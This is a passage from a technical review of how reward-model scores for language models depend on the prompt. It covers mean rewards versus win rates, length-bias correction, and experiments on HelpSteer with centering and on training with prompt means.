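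Wang, Lin and colleagues take the GPT-4 results as evidence that SRS does not win by reward hacking. This evidence is weaker than it looks because ties count as successes. If two policies are equally good, the share of wins and ties is 50% plus half the share of ties. With ties on 19% of prompts, two equal policies would reach the 59.3% in the third row. The paper also describes a check in which one reward model steers the policy and another scores the results. This check tests more directly whether SRS merely exploits one model's errors.

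Two other papers from 2026 add a separate judge to their reward averages. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same 1,024 test prompts for its reward models and GPT-4o-mini, which rank the methods in broadly the same order. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, while the scores from the reward model and the cost model, which measures harmfulness, had a correlation of 0.13. A general-purpose judge may therefore miss a trade-off that specialised models can measure.

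*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports the average and the highest reward of four responses to each prompt. The offset cancels when methods are compared on either measure. A method can raise the highest reward just by producing more varied responses, so the average better reflects what a user would get from a single response.

#### A rule that depends on zero

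A recipe can also make training depend on the absolute level of the score. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for tuning an open language model, the last stage uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and penalizes overlong responses only when their scores are positive. A prompt's offset can therefore put all its responses below zero, where the penalty gives the policy no reason to be brief.

This could matter for many prompts, because negative scores are common in the data. The chosen responses in HH-RLHF average −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. Qwen3-8B's responses to HH-RLHF prompts averaged 2.76 in Wang, Lin and colleagues' test, which is far higher if the same reward model produced all three averages. The difference probably reflects the responses more than the prompts, since the responses in HH-RLHF are much shorter and come from older models. The policy's own responses during training would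 then receive positive scores more often than the data set suggests.

### Win rate

A win rate compares two policies on each prompt and counts how often one scores higher:

win rate of A = share of prompts where r(x, A's response) > r(x, reference response)

The developer chooses the policy that generates the reference responses. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the model being steered and notes that any other policy could take its place.

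A win rate compares responses only within a prompt, so the offset cancels before any averaging. It is therefore meaningful by itself, unlike a mean reward. If ties count as half a win, 50% means the two policies are level according to the reward model, whatever the topics or offsets. Stretching the scores for one prompt doesn't change the win rate either, whereas it would make that prompt count for more in a mean reward.

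The drawback of a win rate is that it ignores how much better a response is. Suppose B scores 0.1 higher than A on nine prompts and 2.0 lower on the tenth. B's win rate is 90%, but its mean reward is 0.11 lower. The mean is the better measure if B's tenth response was dangerous advice, but the win rate is better if the reward model simply has an unusually wide scale on that prompt.

A compromise is to average the Bradley–Terry probability σ(r_B − r_A) over the prompts, which gives B 48.4% in this example. Small leads then count for little, and no single loss, however large, counts for more than one prompt.

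Win rates also help when policies answer different prompts, but they don't fully solve the problem. In the earlier example with short and long prompts, suppose both policies are compared with a reference whose quality is 0.5 on every prompt. Using the averaged probability, and treating each score as equal to its average, A gets 50% and B gets 62%, which is the right order despite the unequal test sets. But if the reference is one point better on long prompts, A gets 45% and B gets 43%, because B mostly answered long prompts, where the reference was stronger. Win rates remove the offset, but they still depend on how the reference's quality varies across prompts.

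Neither measure protects against reward hacking, since wording that the reward model overrates raises both.

### Correcting for response length

Response length is one of the best-known features that reward models overrate. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the effect of prompt length but not a bonus for the longer response, so a model that writes longer responses can gain in both mean reward and win rate.

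In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ranked 184 language models using eight reward models with a marked preference for long answers, and tried to remove the bonus these gave to length. Each language model had answered the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. Its score was the average Bradley–Terry probability, across instructions, that its answer was better than that of a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-4.

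Their method assumes that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the response's length. It has three steps:

1. Collect the scores and character counts of all the responses.
2. Fit a smooth curve that predicts a response's score from its length, giving nearby lengths more weight.
3. In each comparison, subtract the difference that the curve predicts from the actual difference in score.

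If an answer scores 1.5 points above the baseline, and the curve predicts a lead of 1.0 for an answer of that length, the corrected lead is 0.5. The method needs no new labels or training. Huang and colleagues could correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

Corrected rankings agreed better with rankings from GPT-4 and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. With the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the rank correlation reached 0.975 with the length-adjusted AlpacaEval ranking and 0.951 with Chatbot Arena. These correlations are high, but the models ranged from weak ones to the strongest of 2024, which makes them easier to rank than five similar models.

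Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model could move up the ranking by changing the length of its answers. They asked the same five models to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible, and measured how much the win rate varied. Across the eight reward models, this variation was between 9.0% and 11.8% with the correction, and between 12.1% and 37.8% with a common alternative that subtracts 0.001 points per character. They explain that reward models score on different scales, so the same penalty is too strong for some and negligible for others.

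The correction removes some real differences in quality along with the bias. It assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. When a question needs a detailed answer, a longer answer may deserve its higher score.

Prompt offsets can also bias the length correction. Although the final comparisons are within prompts, the curve comes from scores pooled over all the instructions. Suppose that factual questions draw answers of about 300 characters and have an offset of +1, while essay requests draw about 3,000 characters and have an offset of −1. The curve will show long responses scoring 2 points lower, even if the reward model has no preference for length within any prompt. If the curve is roughly straight, the correction will give an answer an undeserved bonus of about 0.7 points for being 1,000 characters longer than its rival.

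Huang and colleagues could have avoided this, because they had answers from 184 models to every instruction. Subtracting each instruction's average score and average length before fitting the curve would have removed the offsets and left only the relation between length and score among answers to the same instruction.

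## Two tests on HelpSteer: removing the prompt mean and training on it

A developer who doesn't trust reward model scores to be comparable across prompts can subtract each prompt's mean score, or train the model on ratings that determine that mean. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested both methods on HelpSteer, using its human ratings as an outside check on which responses a filter should keep. Subtracting the mean made the filter worse, and training on the ratings made it better.

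### The Poolwise protocol

Their protocol, Poolwise, simulates how a developer would filter a data set by score. It pools the responses to all prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores, and averages the human ratings of the kept responses. The HelpSteer pool has 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, so Poolwise keeps 454 for each scorer.

As a baseline, keeping 454 responses at random would give an average rating of 2.83 on the scale of 0 to 4. Keeping the 454 with the highest human ratings would give 3.73, the highest average any scorer could reach.

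Poolwise separately reports within-prompt accuracy, which is how often the scorer gives the higher score to the better-rated of two responses to the same prompt. It does so because a prompt offset can change which responses are kept without affecting within-prompt accuracy.

They compute confidence intervals by resampling the prompts many times and repeating the whole selection each time, because a different set of prompts would also change the cut-off.

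### Subtracting the mean of reference responses

For the first test, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two small open models, each wrote six new responses to every prompt. The reward model scored these twelve references, and the centered score of a rated response is

centered score = r(x, y) − (mean score of the twelve references for x)

Subtracting the prompt mean shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so within-prompt accuracy cannot change. The reference responses are separate from the rated ones, so no rated response affects its own baseline.

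Centering lowered the average rating of the kept set for all six reward models, and every 95% interval was entirely below zero.

| Reward model | Mean rating kept, raw scores | Change after centering | Share of kept set replaced | Mean rating of responses that entered | Mean rating of responses that left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
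| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

Centering removed about three quarters of the first model's advantage over random selection and about a seventh of DPA's. The loss appeared at every tested share of responses kept, from 10% to 70%, and was largest at 10% for five of the six models.

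The last three columns explain the change, because

change = (share replaced) × (mean rating of entering responses − mean rating of leaving responses)

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. For four of the six models, the responses that entered had a lower average rating than the whole pool, so randomly drawn replacements would have been better on average.

The swaps moved the selection from prompts with good answers to prompts with bad ones. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided the prompts into thirds by the average rating of their responses, the selection after centering had 29 to 102 fewer responses from the highest-rated third and 28 to 91 more from the lowest-rated third.

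This happens because centering removes the references' average quality along with the prompt offset. Suppose every model answers a clear factual question well but struggles with a confusing one. A response rated 4 to the clear question is no better than its references, so its centered score is about zero. A response rated 2 to the confusing question may be better than its references, in which case the filter ranks it above the first response.

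HelpSteer's prompts do differ in this way, with a between-prompt share of 0.26 for the human ratings, and the reward models' prompt means partly track those differences. Centering hurt performance, which shows that the means contain more useful signal than noise on this data set, though the offsets could still be large. "Quality" here means a single annotator's rating, and that annotator may have been more generous on some kinds of prompt than on others.

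#### How much the filter gains from each kind of ranking

Filtering responses across many prompts involves choosing how many to take from each prompt and which ones. To separate these choices, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept each reward model's ranking within every prompt and used the human ratings to find the best number of top responses to take from each. The resulting average was 0.035 to 0.055 points below the 3.73 limit. Filtering by raw scores gave an average another 0.36 to 0.48 points lower.

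At this retention rate, then, a reward model loses far more by taking responses from the wrong prompts than by ranking responses wrongly within a prompt. Not all of the 0.36 to 0.48 points are achievable, though, because the calculation uses the same noisy ratings to choose responses and to score them, so part of the gain comes from ratings that are high by chance.

### Removing part of the mean

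If the prompt mean is a mixture of quality and offset, subtracting part of it might work better than subtracting all or none. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried

r(x, y) − λ · (mean score of the references for x)

with λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They chose the best λ on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. The best value was 0 in every case except one half for the Tulu model, where it was 0.1.

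They also fitted a formula that predicts the human rating from two parts of the score:

predicted rating = a + b₁ · (r(x, y) − m(x)) + b₂ · m(x)

where m(x) is the reference mean. Raw scores correspond to equal weights b₁ and b₂, and centering to b₂ = 0. Unlike λ, the fitted weights can also make the prompt mean count for more than it does in the raw score. On prompts outside the fit, the result differed from raw scores by −0.011 to +0.018 points, which is too little to matter.

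Predictors that used one part alone did worse. The centered-only predictor scored 0.08 to 0.35 points lower, and the prompt-only predictor, which gives all four responses to a prompt the same value, scored 0.09 to 0.32 lower. For both Skywork models, the prompt-only predictor selected better responses than the centered one (3.05 against 2.94 and 3.15 against 2.95), although it can't rank responses to the same prompt.

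Centering should work better on HelpSteer2, because its human helpfulness ratings hardly differ between prompts and there is little real signal to remove. The researchers centered each response's score by subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt. This reduced the share of kept responses that raters had placed below the other response from 21–27% to 10–18%. But the average rating of the kept responses also fell, by 0.01 to 0.24 points.

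One reason may be that a response can win by a wide margin because its rival is terrible, as with *Magpie*'s reward difference. Another may be that a single response makes a noisy baseline. On HelpSteer, subtracting the score of one other rated response lowered results by 0.19 to 0.30 points, and subtracting the average of three lowered them by 0.14 to 0.21. The HelpSteer2 result is therefore weak evidence of how centering on twelve references would work on that dataset.

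### Summaries, checkable instructions and closed judges

Ratings of general helpfulness might be a special case, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the test on two other kinds of data. RoSE is a collection of news summaries with human annotations of their content. They used 500 articles with eight summaries each and measured how much of the key content the kept summaries included, on a scale of 0 to 1. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. They used six responses per prompt and measured the share of kept responses that passed the strict check.

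| Reward model | Change in summary content (RoSE) | Change in pass rate (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.025 | −0.096 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | −0.007 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | +0.003 | −0.059 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.024 | −0.101 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | −0.009 | −0.107 |

ArmoRM on summaries is the only case without a loss, but its interval runs from −0.007 to +0.015, so centering may have made no difference there. The Tulu model's interval on summaries also includes zero.

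The IFEval losses are consistent across models, probably because centering removes the information a filter needs to choose between prompts. All six responses passed the check for 218 prompts, and all six failed for 54, so for half of the prompts it makes no difference which response a filter picks. On these prompts, a filter can gain only by taking more responses from the 218 and fewer from the 54.

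Two closed models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the same result on HelpSteer. Each model's score for a response was the average of ten ratings from 1 to 5. The sets selected by raw scores had average ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, and centering lowered these by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

The closed judges also show that a judge can do well at pooled selection and still choose poorly within a prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave equal scores to 36% of the within-prompt pairs, because averages of ten whole numbers often coincide. Its within-prompt accuracy was 75% on the pairs it separated and 48% if ties count as errors, but its pooled selection was about as good as that of the dedicated reward models. *When LLM judge scores look good but best-of-N decisions fail* (Landesberg, 2026) starts from this problem and splits a judge's agreement with people into a part between prompts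 and a part within prompts. A judge that recognises which questions usually get good answers can agree well with people overall and still be a poor guide to the best of several answers to one question.

### The choice of reference generator

The size of the loss depends on which model writes the references. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared six references per prompt from each of three generators. Phi-3.5-mini is a small open model they added later.

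| Reward model | Loss with Qwen references | Loss with Llama references | Loss with Phi references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Every entry is a loss, but the loss for URM is almost three times as large with Qwen references as with Phi references. The interval for DPA with Phi references includes zero. Using all eighteen references instead of the original twelve changed the loss by at most 0.035, so more samples would not resolve these differences. Generators differ in which prompts they answer badly, so each generator's baseline removes a different part of the real quality.

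The references were also longer than the rated responses they served as a baseline for. Their median length was 145 words (Qwen) and 169 words (Llama), compared with 60 for the rated responses. Centering might cause a different loss when the references come from the same model as the data, but it still did harm on IFEval, where the responses and references came from the same two generators.

### Training on the prompt mean

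The second test changes the reward model's training. The regression loss for a prompt has one part about differences between its responses and another about their level, (mean score − mean rating)². Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same network that differ only in the level part:

- With correct means, the target for the prompt's average score is its own average rating, which is ordinary regression.
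- With permuted means, the target is the average rating of another prompt, assigned at random.
- With no mean term, the level part is missing, so the network can put a prompt at any level, as under Bradley–Terry training.

The permuted version is a control, since it would also improve if any target for the level helped, for example by keeping scores within a sensible range.

They trained Qwen3 networks with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. They trained every version from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order and for the same number of steps, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows results on 1,123 prompts outside the training data, where random selection gives 2.85.

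| Network | Training target for the level | Mean rating of kept 30% | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct means | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | permuted means | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | no mean term | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct means | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | permuted means | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | no mean term | 3.202 | 74.2% |

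Training with the correct prompt means raised the average rating of the kept set by 0.10 to 0.12 points over the other two versions. The gain appeared with all five seeds at both network sizes, and all four intervals exclude zero. Compared with random selection, the larger network raised the average rating by 0.38 points without a mean term and by 0.50 with the correct means, about a third more.

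The network without a mean term has the best within-prompt accuracy at both sizes, so a developer who compared these models on RewardBench-style pairs would pick it even though it filters worse. The accuracy gap is only 0.8 points, which is too small to conclude that training on levels damages ranking.

The two measures conflict less among finished reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the best of nine scorers on half of the HelpSteer prompts, once by within-prompt accuracy and once by the rating of the kept set. Both rules chose ArmoRM on one half, but DPA had the highest accuracy on the other. Choosing by the kept set's rating gained 0.04 points on average on the held-out prompts, and the gain vanished when they left out the 57 prompts whose four responses had the same rating.

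#### Permuted means as a kind of centering

The permuted version performed about as well as the version without a mean term. Since nothing in a prompt predicts a randomly assigned target, the best guess for a new prompt is the overall average rating. Training on permuted means should therefore push all prompts towards the same average score.

Measurements from a second set of networks, described below, fit this account. For the 1.7-billion-parameter networks, the between-prompt share on HelpSteer2 was 0.20 with permuted means, 0.33 with correct means and 0.46 with no mean term. Reference centering made selection by such networks worse by 0.07 points for the permuted version, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for the other two, presumably because the permuted version had less of its level left to remove.

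The Advantage Model's loss also pulls every prompt's average score towards the same value. The permuted result suggests that such a model would lose information that is useful for filtering across prompts, even if equal averages help in reinforcement learning.

#### Training on pairs from HelpSteer2

The second set of networks learned from HelpSteer2's 6,667 preference pairs that were not ties, again with five seeds. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included Bradley–Terry training here and tested all the networks on the 378 HelpSteer prompts from the first test. These are the results for the larger network:

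| Training | Mean rating of kept 30% | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with correct means | 3.222 | 68.1% |
| Regression with permuted means | 3.144 | 66.4% |
| Regression with no mean term | 3.162 | 65.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 3.042 | 66.8% |

Wang and colleagues proposed in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that regression models, but not Bradley–Terry models, suit filtering by an absolute score. The 0.18-point gap between regression and Bradley–Terry training is the most direct evidence for this rule in these experiments. Bradley–Terry scores were still informative across prompts, beating random selection by about 0.21 points, a little over half of regression's gain.

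Mean ratings help here, even though HelpSteer2's ratings hardly differ between prompts in any consistent way, because the average rating still varies between pairs. Some pairs contain two good answers and others two bad ones. A network that learns only the difference between the answers treats a pair rated 4 and 3 like a pair rated 2 and 1. If it also learns the mean, it can distinguish these pairs and learn which features make a response good in absolute terms.

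The version with correct means was also better at ranking responses to the same prompt, so part of its gain could come from ranking. The researchers checked this by having each network pick the best of four responses to each prompt. In this test, correct means beat permuted means by only 0.02 rating points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 0.08 in pooled selection. Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing between prompts.

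Two features of the design favour the version with correct means. The researchers tuned the training settings for that version and reused them for the two controls, which might have done better with their own. In the experiment on HelpSteer's own training data, the training and test ratings came from the same collection procedure, so a network could gain by learning the annotators' habits, including any tendency to rate some topics more generously. Those habits probably don't explain the whole gain, because there was also a gain on a different data set after training on HelpSteer2.

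### Does a better-rated selection train a better policy?

People filter data to get a better policy, so higher ratings for the kept responses are only an intermediate result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a preliminary test of the effect on the policy. They kept 30% of a training pool once by raw score and once by centered score, and used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set of 2,449 pairs. Only about 46% of the pairs in each set were also in the other.

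The resulting policies were indistinguishable. A 70-billion-parameter judge preferred one to the other in 51% of comparisons (interval 49% to 54%). A second judge compared policies trained with a method that updates fewer weights, and the result was also 51% (49% to 52%).

This is weak evidence that the choice of filter doesn't matter, because the training itself had hardly any measurable effect. Each trained policy won just 50% to 51% of comparisons against the model it started from, and a test that can't detect the effect of training can't detect a difference between two trained policies either. The judges were also unreliable on these responses. For the policies trained with the method that needs less compute, one judge gave the same verdict after the order of the responses was swapped on only 22% to 27% of the prompts, and the other on only 8% to 12%. Testing whether a difference of 0.3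 rating points in the data improves the policy would take a larger training set or a starting model with more to learn.

The evidence for the selection results is also limited. The centering test used only 378 HelpSteer prompts, with one person's rating for each response. The tests on summaries and checkable instructions add evidence, but they change the subject, the source of the responses and the measure of quality all at once.

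### Other sources of information about the level

Developers can teach a reward model the level of a prompt using ratings from paid annotators, information from users, comparisons across prompts, or judgments from annotators who may reject every answer.

#### User satisfaction

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took conversations from WildChat and used a language model to judge from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous response. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% of messages were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Discarding the neutral cases left 186,000 responses, rated on a four-step scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

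Their reward model answers three yes-or-no questions about a response, whether its satisfaction level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

A response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. Raising every score for a prompt would make these probabilities wrong, so the labels constrain the overall level of a prompt's scores, much as the two quality bars do in the method of Fang and colleagues.

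Peng and colleagues argue that such scores allow one threshold for all queries. To test this, they collected 948 responses to different queries, each with a positive or negative user reaction, and measured how often a reward model scores a randomly chosen positive response above a randomly chosen negative one. Their model did significantly better than reward models trained on preference pairs. But the comparison favours their model, because its training data came from the same source as the test data and was labelled in nearly the same way.

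Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test is more independent. On HelpSteer, WildReward-8B, the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, selected responses with an average rating of 3.24. That is within the range of the six other reward models, so training for comparability gave it no visible advantage. Centering its scores lowered the average rating of its selections by 0.17 points, so the score levels carry information.

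Satisfaction also depends on things other than quality. Users often object when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and training on these objections would make a reward model score refusals low. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and corrected 572 labels. On prompts where refusing is right, their 4-billion-parameter model was 90% accurate with the correction and 29% accurate without it. These few labels shifted the scores of a whole kind of response, and subtler differences, such as one group of users complaining more readily than another, would be harder to find.

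#### Comparisons across prompts

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes that annotators also compare responses to different prompts. The wider gaps in quality should make the labels more accurate. In a simple model of this gain, an annotator picks the truly better response with probability σ(β · Δ), where Δ is the gap in quality and β is the annotator's skill. If the quality of responses to one prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the share of correct labels depends only on β²s². It is about 67.5% when β²s² is 1, 72.5% when it is 2, and 77.8% when it is 4.

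If half of all variation in quality lies between prompts, comparing responses across prompts doubles the variance of the quality gap between them, which has the same effect as doubling s². Accuracy then rises from 67.5% to 72.5%. In HelpSteer's human ratings, the between-prompt share is 0.26, so accuracy would rise only to about 70%.

This calculation assumes annotators are equally skilled at both kinds of comparison. If comparing a recipe with a proof halves β, β²s² falls to a quarter of its value, which more than cancels the gain from wider gaps. Less accurate labels could still be worth collecting for a filter, because labels within a prompt contain no direct information about the offset, however accurate they are.

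#### An option to reject all answers

A smaller change to the usual procedure is to let annotators reject both answers to a prompt. In the standard model of choice with such an option, rejecting has a fixed score of 0 and competes with the two answers:

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂))

Adding an offset to a prompt's scores now changes the prediction. With the original scores of prompts E and H from the first section, the model predicts that annotators reject both answers about 4% of the time for E and about 35% for H. With the shifted scores, it predicts 16% and 11%. A few dozen annotations per prompt would show which set of scores is closer to the truth, and a network that shares its weights across prompts would need far fewer.

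With this option, a score of 0 also means that an annotator who sees only that response is as likely to accept it as to reject it. A cut-off at 0, like the one Yuan and colleagues used for their logic problems, would therefore keep the responses that most annotators find acceptable. But annotators may accept a half-right answer to a hard question and reject a slightly flawed answer to an easy one. The scores would then be comparable in how acceptable people find a response given the question, but not in how good it is.
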